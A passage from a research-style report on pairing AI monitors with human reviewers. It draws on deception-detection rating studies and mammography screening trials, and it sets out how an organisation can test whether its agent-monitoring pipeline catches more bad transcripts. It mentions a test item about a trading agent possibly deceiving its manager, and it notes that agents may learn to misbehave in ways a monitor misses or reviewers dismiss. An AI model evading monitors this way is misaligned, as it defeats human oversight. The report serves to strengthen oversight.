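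However, the assisted group could include anyone who had taken part before, so some of those two points may be due to practice. By a later round, the pool of raters had improved, and unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with these unassisted raters reached 90.3%, about half the improvement the researchers had obtained with quotations. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered people's accuracy overall. An organisation that chooses a form of assistance for new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

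Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items about which the AI was least confident, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from items the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the items it got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Participants chose one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong.

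The same researchers also had the AI split each item into smaller questions, answer the ones it was sure of and leave the rest to people. This failed on all 17 deception items in the test. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI wrote ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no opportunity to correct the mistake.

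Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. One group of raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them. Another group worked through smaller questions from Gemini, many of them already filled in. The table gives the accuracy of the human majority. The ceilings with assistance and the figures for items that the AI got right can be calculated from the other results.

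| | Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's suggestions | Unassisted, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's smaller questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

Gemini's help made reviewers two points more accurate, but they improved by agreeing with Gemini more often, and they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. The highest accuracy any router could achieve with their answers fell by about five points. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would have welcomed the help without seeing this drop.

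One item shows how this happens. An AI trading agent received an insider tip, bought shares and then told its manager that the tip was part of the reason. The correct answer was that the message was not deceptive, and all three unassisted people chose it. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers but gave stronger arguments that the agent was hiding its real reasons. All three people who saw them called the message deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted group. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to people, but this would have corrected the error only if they had not seen Sonnet's suggestions.

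People rarely corrected Sonnet's errors even when they couldn't see which answer it had chosen. When its choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% of the time on users' preferences. Sonnet had written the explanations for all the answers, and the explanation for its own choice may have been more persuasive.

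These comparisons of assistance are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies, and their records do not show whether they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people gave the unassisted answers on the robot tasks, so a few careful individuals could have made unassisted review look better there. But the assisted raters did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, a pattern that Buçinca and colleagues also found in their randomised meal experiment. One would expect this pattern if raters were following the AI, whereas less able raters should have done worse on every kind of item.

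The groupings are also imperfect because the researchers classified items by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave alone, not by the advice people saw. On web-search questions, the models could search when they answered alone but not when they assisted. Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on those questions by 26 points, and much of that loss may come from poor suggestions rather than from a general effect of assistance.

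### Why routing worked for fact-checking

The fact-checking study succeeded mainly because people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI was unsure. In Xu and colleagues' study, the majority answer among people was right on only 35.2% of the test items where the AI was least confident, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Those items were hard for both, so handing them to people could not help on average.

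The fact-checkers also did only one kind of task, which mattered because a confidence of 60% then means roughly the same thing each time, so a single cut-off can work. Shi and colleagues' items were much more varied. When Sonnet's five answers to a cultural question differed, people were right and Sonnet wrong in 33 cases, and the reverse was true in 17. When its answers to a reasoning puzzle differed, people were right and Sonnet wrong in 11 cases, and the reverse was true in 17. A rule that treats both kinds of doubt alike will send people many cases that the model is more likely to get right. This is one reason to fit a separate rule for each kind of transcript, if there are enough labelled cases.

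People could also look things up, and all three studies found some gain from routing on questions that a web search could answer. Routing raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3% in Xu and colleagues' study, and from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2% in Shi and colleagues' study. A search gives people evidence that the AI may not have found and lets them check an answer instead of relying on intuition. Reviewers can get the same benefits by opening an agent's files.

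However, Gemini alone was right on 89.2% of the web-search questions, three percentage points more than Sonnet and people combined. An organisation using Sonnet would have improved its accuracy on these questions more by switching to Gemini than by hiring reviewers.

### What accuracy conceals about detection

All three studies measured accuracy and used routing rules designed to maximise it. None tested whether the pair would detect more bad cases at the same false alarm rate. The two measures could give very different results, because most monitors are used to find rare cases, while the deception datasets consisted mostly of deceptive ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, 202 of the 306 transcripts were deceptive.

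Shi and colleagues' counts of disagreements give a rough idea of how the simpler "either" and "both" rules described earlier would have performed. In one group of items, the question was whether a trading agent's report was deceptive, and in another, whether a robot should refuse a clearly described household task. The table shows how each rule would have changed Sonnet's results, if a refusal counts as a flag.

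| Task | Rule | Change in bad cases flagged | Change in false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading agents' reports | Either flags | 0 | +2 |
| Trading agents' reports | Both flag | −4 | −31 |
| Household tasks | Either flags | +48 | +15 |
| Household tasks | Both flag | −2 | −1 |

On the household tasks, the people would have caught 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet approved, but they would also have added 15 needless refusals. Lowering Sonnet's threshold might not have achieved the same result, because Sonnet approved many unsafe tasks in all five of its runs, so its answers showed no uncertainty about them. On the trading reports, the people found no deception that Sonnet had missed, but they would have removed 31 of its false alarms.

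These gains don't require a router, but someone has to know in advance which rule suits which task. The researchers found these patterns after looking through the results, and the counts are small. The calculation also uses results from people working without AI assistance. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, people detected 89.7% of the dangers without assistance, 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's. They also made fewer false alarms with assistance, so the AI may have changed their threshold as well as their ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

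The participants in all three studies were paid online raters, not specialists. Xu and colleagues note that experts might do much better on, for example, graduate-level science, where the raters' majority answer was right on only 44% of questions. Practice also helped in the fact-checking study, where routing beat the AI by 1.6 points with new raters and 2.6 points with experienced ones. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and neither the radiologists who used CheXpert nor the doctors who worked with GPT-4 beat the AI alone on average.

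The choice of models and tasks also matters. GPT-5-mini, Sonnet and Gemini Flash were not their developers' most capable models, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes. They rejected several monitoring datasets because a model already scored around 95% on them, so people could have added at most about five points.

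## What does medical screening show about independent and sequential reading?

Breast screening is a far better test of how well readers detect rare cases than experiments in which half the cases are bad. In the programmes described here, readers find cancer in roughly 5 to 15 of every 1,000 women. Many of the cancers they miss are found within a few years, so researchers can count those misses too. Screening programmes have also combined AI with human readers in several ways, in studies of tens or hundreds of thousands of women.

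In most European screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), which is called *double reading*. If they find something suspicious, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests. If the readers disagree, or in some programmes whenever either of them flags a case, one or more readers make the final decision in a step called *arbitration* or consensus.

A cancer that appears between two screening rounds is an *interval cancer*. (Medical papers call the detection rate "sensitivity", but here that word still means d′.)

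Double reading is already a strong combination. In Danish data from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the first reader alone detected 63.5% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. Adding a second reader and an arbitrator raised detection to 74.0%, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%. An AI alone did about as well as the first reader. An organisation that adds an AI to double reading is therefore trying to improve on a process in which two people already correct each other's mistakes.

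### The AI as a separate reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, came close to pure independent review. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks in view and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three had read the same mammograms, the researchers could work out what each combination of first readers would have found.

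| First readers | Cases flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of two radiologists with the AI found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. Adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more cancers with 87 more recalls, while adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI found eight more cancers with 160 more recalls. One would expect this if two radiologists miss the same cancers more often than a radiologist and the AI do.

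With a radiologist added as a first reader, screening found 15 more cancers than with the AI alone but led to 695 more recalls, or 46 for each extra cancer. The AI alone led to only 3.5 recalls for each cancer found, and with a lower threshold it might have found some of those 15 cancers without the radiologist. Even "AI alone" included people, since two radiologists still decided which of its flags to act on.

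Those radiologists were much less willing to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged. They recalled 87 of 1,898 such women (5%), compared with 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made them more likely to dismiss the case. Of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 15% of the other women recalled, which suggests that the radiologists held the AI's flags to a stricter standard. The low recall rate could still be right if most of these flags were false alarms. The trial could not show how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed, because it had not yet followed up the women who were not recalled.

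### What arbitration did to the AI's extra catches

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated replacing the second reader with AI on 275,900 past mammograms from seven sites in Britain and Hungary. The AI flagged 111 of 373 interval cancers, while the first human reader had flagged 26. After simulated arbitration, 27 of the AI's 111 were still flagged.

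The simulation method made a result like this likely. When the AI disagreed with the first reader and no arbitrator had originally seen the case, the researchers used the second reader's original verdict, which in those cases always matched the first reader's. So whenever the AI flagged a woman whom both original readers had cleared, the simulation counted her as cleared. Sharma and colleagues thought that live arbitrators, who could see the AI's opinion, might find more cancers.

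Two studies in England tested a Google AI system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the AI on past mammograms of 115,973 women at five screening services. It detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its false alarm rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.8%. (These detection rates look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months.) At services that arbitrate all flagged cases, using the AI as the second reader would have raised the number of cancers flagged before arbitration from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, a gain of 17.7%.

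Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, added the missing arbitration step, using the same AI. They selected 50,000 women from two centres, of whom 45,602 could be included. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. The table shows the share of cancers flagged before arbitration and the share still flagged afterwards.

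| | Two readers: before | Two readers: after | Reader and AI: before | Reader and AI: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| False alarm rate | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the reader and the AI had flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers that came to light later, compared with about 51 for two readers. Arbitration reduced these counts to about 31 and 21. Across all cancers, the final detection rates were 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues' simulation was realistic. By Warren and colleagues' figures, arbitration upheld the AI's flags on about nine of the 37 interval cancers it had flagged (24%), the same share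 as in the simulation.

The arbitrators had some good reasons for overruling the AI. They correctly overruled 74% of its false alarms. They also overruled it on 93 women with cancer, and experts had recorded where the tumour was for 84 of them. The AI had marked only the tumour in 24 of these women, the tumour plus other spots in 20, one of several tumours in four, and the wrong place in 36. A reader who dismissed a harmless spot judged that spot correctly, even though the woman had cancer or would soon develop it.

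Warren and colleagues' AI flagged 27% of interval cancers when a flag anywhere on the woman's images counted, but only 16% when it had to mark the right spot. Similarly, a monitor scored by transcript gets credit for flagging a bad transcript even if it points to a harmless step, and a careful reviewer is likely to dismiss that flag.

Other dismissals came from differences in information. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms. Readers could compare these with the new ones, but the AI could not use them. Seeing no change over three years is a reason to dismiss a mark, although it can mislead. The AI also showed boxes without scores or explanations, so readers could not tell a high-scoring mark from a marginal one. The study does not establish whether readers distrusted the AI itself or would have dismissed the same faint signs if a colleague had pointed them out.

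Eye screening shows why arbitration removes false alarms more reliably than it recovers missed cases. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) combined an AI's verdicts on 6,904 retinal photographs with verdicts that three specialists had recorded separately. The AI and one specialist read each photograph, and another specialist decided when they disagreed, which is equivalent to a majority vote of three. An AI error was therefore corrected only if both specialists were right.

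| Disease | AI's false alarms corrected | AI's misses corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% | 3–30% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% | 46–54% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.6–100% | 0 or 1 of 2 |

Two specialists usually agree that a healthy eye is healthy, but they are less likely to both spot a faint sign that the AI has missed. For macular degeneration, on which specialists often disagreed, the detection rate ranged from 84% to 95% depending on which two people joined the AI. Three specialists without the AI reached 84.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the specialists, because the researchers based the correct answers on the same three people's opinions after discussion.

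### A second look at cases that people have cleared

A screening programme can keep both readers and use the AI to reopen cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in north-east Scotland that hid the AI's output until double reading and any arbitration were over. If the AI had flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled, readers reviewed her case again with the AI's marks. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a similar additional review in a Hungarian programme. ScreenTrustCAD gives comparable figures for the cases that only its AI flagged.

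| | Extra reviews | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Reviews per extra cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,898 | 87 | 19 | 100 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| Hungarian programme | 2,606 | 70 | 24 | 109 |

The three programmes used different arrangements and had different cancer rates, yet each needed roughly 100 to 120 reviews to find one additional cancer. In GEMINI, 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less, and they found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine reading. In four of the 11 cases, readers had already discussed the woman in arbitration and cleared her before the AI's marks prompted another look.

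This arrangement protects against one of the main dangers of sequential review, that a reader will dismiss a cancer because the AI did not flag it. Here the reader decides before seeing the AI's result. Readers who know that the AI will check their decisions might still search less carefully. There was no sign of this in GEMINI, but de Vries and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study may have made their readers more careful than usual. They do not yet know how many interval cancers were dismissed at the second look, and Warren and colleagues' results suggest that there could be many.

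### Sorting the cases and marking the images

The largest gains come from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that used AI in two ways. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms while two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see, whatever the risk score. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

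*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, presents the first safety analysis, covering 80,033 women. According to the nursing news site ONS Voice, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345) than in the control group (83,231).

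Interval cancers, which screening failed to catch in time, are a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, since some of those found might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported interval cancers for the full trial of about 100,000 women. The clinical reference service epocrates gives the detection rate as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same false alarm rate of 1.5%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive or large.

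The total number of interval cancers is weaker evidence. Human Progress' *AI use in breast cancer screening cuts rate of later diagnosis* reports a 12% reduction, but AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* calls the two groups' numbers comparable. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which takes less evidence than showing that it was better.

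MASAI raised the detection rate without raising the false alarm rate, which many studies of human-AI teams never test for. But it compared the combination with two people, not with the AI alone, so it does not establish complementarity. It also doesn't show which part of the AI-supported procedure helped. Using one reader instead of two on low-risk cases is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the gain probably came from the AI's marks or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms they knew to be high-risk.

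Germany's PRAIM study was much larger but had a weaker design. *PRAIM Studie* (Elsner, Gomille and colleagues) covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them screened with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a higher rate than those without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI. If they used it more often for suspicious mammograms, or if those who used it most were also the best readers, the AI group would have had a higher detection rate even if the AI didn't help. The study is good evidence that a programme can use AI at this scale without an obvious loss, but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed.

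### When readers see the AI's marks from the start

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD), which shows a reader a computer's marks, spread through American screening well before modern AI. Sharma and colleagues report that over 83% of facilities adopted it. Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that American facilities raised more false alarms after adopting CAD, without a clear increase in the share of cancers detected. In a test by the British programme, one reader with CAD recalled significantly more women than two readers did.

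One reason was that CAD made so many false marks that readers learned to ignore its marks. Warren and colleagues cite a British study in which CAD made 1.59 false marks per woman, compared with 0.12 for their own AI. If eight women in 1,000 have a cancer that readers could find, that is about 200 false marks for every such cancer with CAD and 15 with the AI.

CAD can also do harm when it fails to mark a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that readers using CAD missed more of these unmarked cancers than people who read the same films without it. Strigini and colleagues' model accounts for this by giving the reader a separate miss rate for unmarked cancers.

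A newer experiment shows that a much better AI can also lower the detection rate. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with the AI's scores and marks. d′ is calculated from the two rates.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
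| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 |
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |

With the AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had previously found. They became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, as the rise in d′ shows, but their detection rate fell because their threshold for calling a case suspicious became stricter. The researchers had set the AI to suit ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its verdicts led the radiologists towards the same standard. After seeing the AI's output, radiologists changed a first reading from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only six times.

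The last row shows the prevalence effect on the same mammograms. The original readers, for whom cancer was rare, used a far stricter threshold than the study's radiologists. Their d′ was also higher, possibly because they knew each woman's symptoms and biopsy history. The study always put the session with AI second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. An organisation would have concluded that the AI made its reviewers worse if it saw only the detection rate, but better if it saw only accuracy, which rose from 74% to 80%.

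### Does it matter when the AI's opinion arrives?

*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of timing the same AI's advice. Three radiologists judged 500 breast ultrasound cases, first alone and then after seeing the AI's assessment. At least four weeks later, they judged 450 of the cases with the assessment on screen from the start. The researchers call this second arrangement "independent", but it is sequential review in this report's terms. The table shows how often each radiologist gave a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless lump.

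| | Alone | Own judgement, then AI | AI from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist 1 | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| Radiologist 2 | 75% | 77% | 83% |
| Radiologist 3 | 73% | 79% | 80% |

The AI alone scored 86%. Radiologists who judged first were more likely to keep their own opinions, which in this case were worse than the AI's, so they missed good advice. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues also missed good advice by sticking to their own opinions. But the session with AI from the start came last for all three radiologists, so familiarity with the cases could account for part of its advantage.

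With the AI on screen from the start, the radiologists' scores also agreed with each other more closely than each radiologist's own unaided scores had agreed between the two sessions. Showing two reviewers the same AI output may therefore improve their individual judgements but reduce the benefit of having two reviewers.

The harm from wrong advice depends partly on who receives it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in mammography. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), they found that wrong AI suggestions influenced radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

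Human readers influence each other in the same way. In the Scottish study, 11 readers assessed 83,265 screenings, and the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers were found, but their data left out interval cancers, where the damage from too much agreement would appear. They also cite earlier comparisons in which second readers who could not see the first opinion found more cancers and recalled more women. Those comparisons support independent review, although part of the gain came with extra false alarms.

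### Is it the AI, or the way people use it?

A pipeline with AI can underperform because the AI is poor or because people use it badly. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept, remove or add to them. The researchers randomly assigned each case a first reader, either the AI or one of five other radiologists, and randomly decided whether to tell the second reader if it was the AI or a radiologist. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists'.

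Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did. The AI had made many more false alarms than the human first readers, 28% compared with 16%. The second readers scrutinised the AI's marks more and removed more of its mistakes, but not enough to make up for the larger number. When the researchers compared cases in which the AI and human first readers were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI, so the lower overall accuracy doesn't show that people work badly with an AI.

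Second readers also corrected more of the first readers' errors when they were told who had read the case first (19%, compared with 14% when they were not told). But the extra scrutiny also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The study had only four second readers and a high proportion of cancers among its cases, so the size of these effects may be different in ordinary screening.

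Few other studies separate the effects of first-reader choice and arbitration so well. ScreenTrustCAD isolates the choice of first readers because every combination used the same AI on the same women. Warren and colleagues isolate arbitration by measuring the same flags before and after people judged them. Their comparison is the clearest evidence that a good independent detector can lose most of its advantage during arbitration.

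Screening trials cannot yet show whether it is generally better for radiologists to see the AI's marks while reading or to read without them. MASAI, where radiologists saw the marks, found about 20% more cancers than ordinary double reading. ScreenTrustCAD, where they did not, found 4% more with one radiologist and the AI. But the trials also differed in how many people read each case and in how they set the AI's threshold. A fair comparison would randomly assign women to the same AI as either a hidden reader or a visible aid, and none of the trials did this.

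### From tumours to agents

The most transferable finding is that arbitrators dismissed most flags raised only by the AI, including many for real cancers, partly because they could not see what the AI had responded to. Reviewers of agent transcripts face the same problem if a monitor gives them a score without pointing to a step. They may be better placed to solve it, though, because they can often open the file that an agent changed or ask its user what it was meant to do. A radiologist cannot resolve a faint shadow by looking at it for longer. The equivalent in screening is to recall the woman for more tests, which is costly and frightening enough that readers hesitate to do it.

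Other screening results transfer less well to the review of AI agents. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years' experience, and screening services check their readers' results against later diagnoses. Few reviewers of AI agents can have comparable practice, because the work is new and they may never learn which of the transcripts they cleared were bad. If Dratsch and colleagues' finding holds for these reviewers, a wrong verdict from the monitor will sway them more easily.

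Tumours also look much the same from one year to the next, and a biopsy can usually settle whether one is present. Even so, the AI's threshold did not stay suitable for long. Kelly and colleagues found that it recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older type of machine and 10.9% on a newer one. When they ran it silently at two live services, with a threshold based on data from years earlier, it flagged 11–12% of women while first readers flagged 4–5%, and the researchers had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. An agent's behaviour can change with each new model or tool, and people can disagree about whether an action was misbehaviour, so a monitor's threshold will probably need checking more often.

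Finally, unlike a tumour, an agent may adapt to its monitor by shifting towards behaviour the monitor misses. If reviewers routinely dismiss flags that have no obvious explanation, the agent may also learn to misbehave in ways that are hard to explain.

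## How can an organisation test whether its own pipeline works?

Results from breast screening or from paid online raters can suggest which arrangement to try, but an organisation's own monitor, reviewers and agents may behave differently. To find out whether its pipeline catches more than the monitor alone, the organisation needs an experiment in which people and the monitor judge the same cases. For agent transcripts, it could go as follows:

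1. Before collecting any data, write down the comparison that will settle the question, such as the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, and the smallest gain that would justify paying for reviewers.
2. Gather bad and harmless transcripts with known answers, and split them into a tuning set and a test set. Keep variants of one transcript on the same side of the split, as Shi and colleagues did with questions drawn from the same conversation. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of the tuning cases.
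3. Run the monitor on every transcript and store its scores where reviewers cannot see them.
4. Have two people judge each transcript, one unaided and one who sees the monitor's output. Decide at random who judges which transcripts. Each reviewer should work in both conditions, on different transcripts, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. Half should start unaided and half with the output, so that practice favours neither condition.
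5. Ask reviewers for a suspicion rating as well as a verdict. On the tuning set, find the cut-off at which each arrangement reaches the agreed false alarm rate, then leave the cut-offs alone.
6. Record how long each judgement takes. If an assisted reading takes 12 minutes and an unaided one takes eight, the fair comparison is between two assisted readings and three unaided ones.

The organisation can also use the unaided verdicts to test independent review without recruiting another group, by combining them with the monitor's stored scores under any fixed rule. Unaided reviewers should know that the monitor exists if they would know it in practice, because this may affect how hard they search. If the real pipeline has later steps, such as arbitration, the test should include them and count only the bad transcripts that someone finally acts on.

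### What to report

Suppose an organisation runs this test on 400 bad and 1,000 harmless transcripts. The figures in the table are invented.

| Monitor | Reviewer | Bad, unaided reviewer | Bad, assisted reviewer | Harmless, unaided reviewer | Harmless, assisted reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | Flags | 220 | 270 | 2 | 6 |
| Flags | Clears | 80 | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| Clears | Flags | 40 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
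| Clears | Clears | 60 | 85 | 982 | 986 |

The monitor and both groups of reviewers each raise ten false alarms, so their detection rates can be compared directly. The monitor catches 75% of the bad transcripts, unaided reviewers 65% and assisted reviewers 71%. Someone who saw only these totals would probably show reviewers the monitor's output.

Splitting the results by whether the monitor was right instead favours unaided reviewers. They catch 40 of the 100 bad transcripts that the monitor missed, while assisted reviewers catch 15. Under the "either" rule, the monitor and an unaided reviewer catch 340 bad transcripts with 18 false alarms. If the monitor's scores follow the bell-curve model, the monitor alone could catch about 327 at that false alarm rate. With an assisted reviewer, the rule catches 315 with 14 false alarms, and the monitor alone would catch about 316, so in this example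 only the unaided reviewer improves detection.

Even that advantage of 13 transcripts could be luck. With 18 false alarms in 1,000 harmless transcripts, the underlying false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 2.8%. Over that range, the monitor alone would catch 76% to 86% of bad transcripts, which includes the pair's 85%. The organisation would need more harmless transcripts as well as more bad ones.

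### Measuring the error correlation

Among the bad transcripts in the table, φ is 0.30 between the monitor and unaided reviewers and 0.72 between the monitor and assisted reviewers. With 400 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.30 runs from about 0.20 to 0.40. With 100, it would run from about 0.10 to 0.50, which is too wide to be very useful.

Among the harmless transcripts, the unaided φ of 0.19 depends on two shared false alarms. It would have been about zero with none and 0.49 with five. This sensitivity matters because even a small overlap in false alarms greatly weakens the evidence from a second flag when bad cases are rare.

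The interval should also allow for the choice of reviewers, since another group might have made different mistakes. One way is to redraw both cases and reviewers at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the result varies. Shi and colleagues did this for individual raters' accuracy. On 58 questions about when groups should be treated differently, raters averaged 37.9%, with an interval from 24% to 55%. The majority vote had the same accuracy, but its interval was narrower (26% to 50%) because it allowed only for the choice of questions.

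φ also depends on how often each source errs, so it can change when the relationship between the underlying scores has not. Under the bell-curve model with a score correlation ρ of 0.6, two equally good detectors have these values of φ:

| Share of cases each gets wrong | φ |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.18 |

An organisation that improved both detectors could therefore see φ fall and wrongly conclude that the detectors' scores had become more independent. Unequal error rates also limit how high φ can go. If a monitor misses 40% of bad cases and a reviewer misses 10%, φ cannot exceed 0.41, even if the monitor misses every case that the reviewer misses. To compare pairs with different error rates, an analyst can estimate ρ from the four counts (the *tetrachoric correlation*), although the estimate relies on the bell-curve model. The results should always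 include the four counts.

Pooling easy and hard cases raises φ further. For any division of the cases into groups,

pooled excess joint error = average excess joint error within groups + covariance of the two error rates across groups

In the earlier example of easy and hard transcripts, the first term is zero and the second is 6.25 percentage points, which gives the φ of 0.30. If only a tenth of the transcripts were hard, φ would be 0.25, so the choice of test cases partly determines φ.

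The pooled figure is still the right one for predicting how many cases the reviewer and the monitor will both miss, as long as the test has the same mix of cases as real work. But it does not show that they share a particular weakness. To look for one, the organisation should calculate φ separately for each kind of misbehaviour and level of difficulty.

### How many cases the test needs

When two systems judge the same cases, only those on which exactly one of them is right help to show which is better. Let D be the share of such cases and g the net gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed is approximately

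n = 7.85 × D ÷ g²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal curve. Suppose the pipeline alone is right on 7% of cases and the monitor alone on 5%. Then D is 12%, g is two percentage points, and the test needs about 2,350 cases. The pipeline would win about 165 of them and the monitor about 118.

| Net gain | Cases needed if D is 6% | If D is 12% | If D is 24% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1,180 | 2,350 | 4,710 |
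| 5 points | 190 | 380 | 750 |

Testing each system on different cases would be far less efficient. The organisation would need about 8,100 cases for each system to distinguish detection rates of 70% and 72%.

If an organisation is testing for a gain in the detection rate, all 2,350 cases must be bad. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would have to check about 2.35 million ordinary transcripts to find that many, so in practice it has to plant them.

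The formula also leaves out differences between reviewers. Suppose reviewers' true detection rates have a standard deviation of five points, and the organisation compares ten assisted reviewers with ten different unaided ones. Chance differences between the two groups then add an error to the comparison with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and adding cases does not reduce it. Having each reviewer work both with and without assistance removes most of this error.

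Detecting small gains requires a very large test. Xu and colleagues had a 5.4% chance of detecting their 0.4-point gain, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no gain. If routing changed whether the answer was right on 3% of their items, a proper test would have needed about 14,700 items, and they had 952. A null result from such a small test does not show that the pipeline adds nothing. An organisation that can produce only 400 bad cases should plan to detect gains of around five points and publish the confidence interval.

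### Planting bad cases

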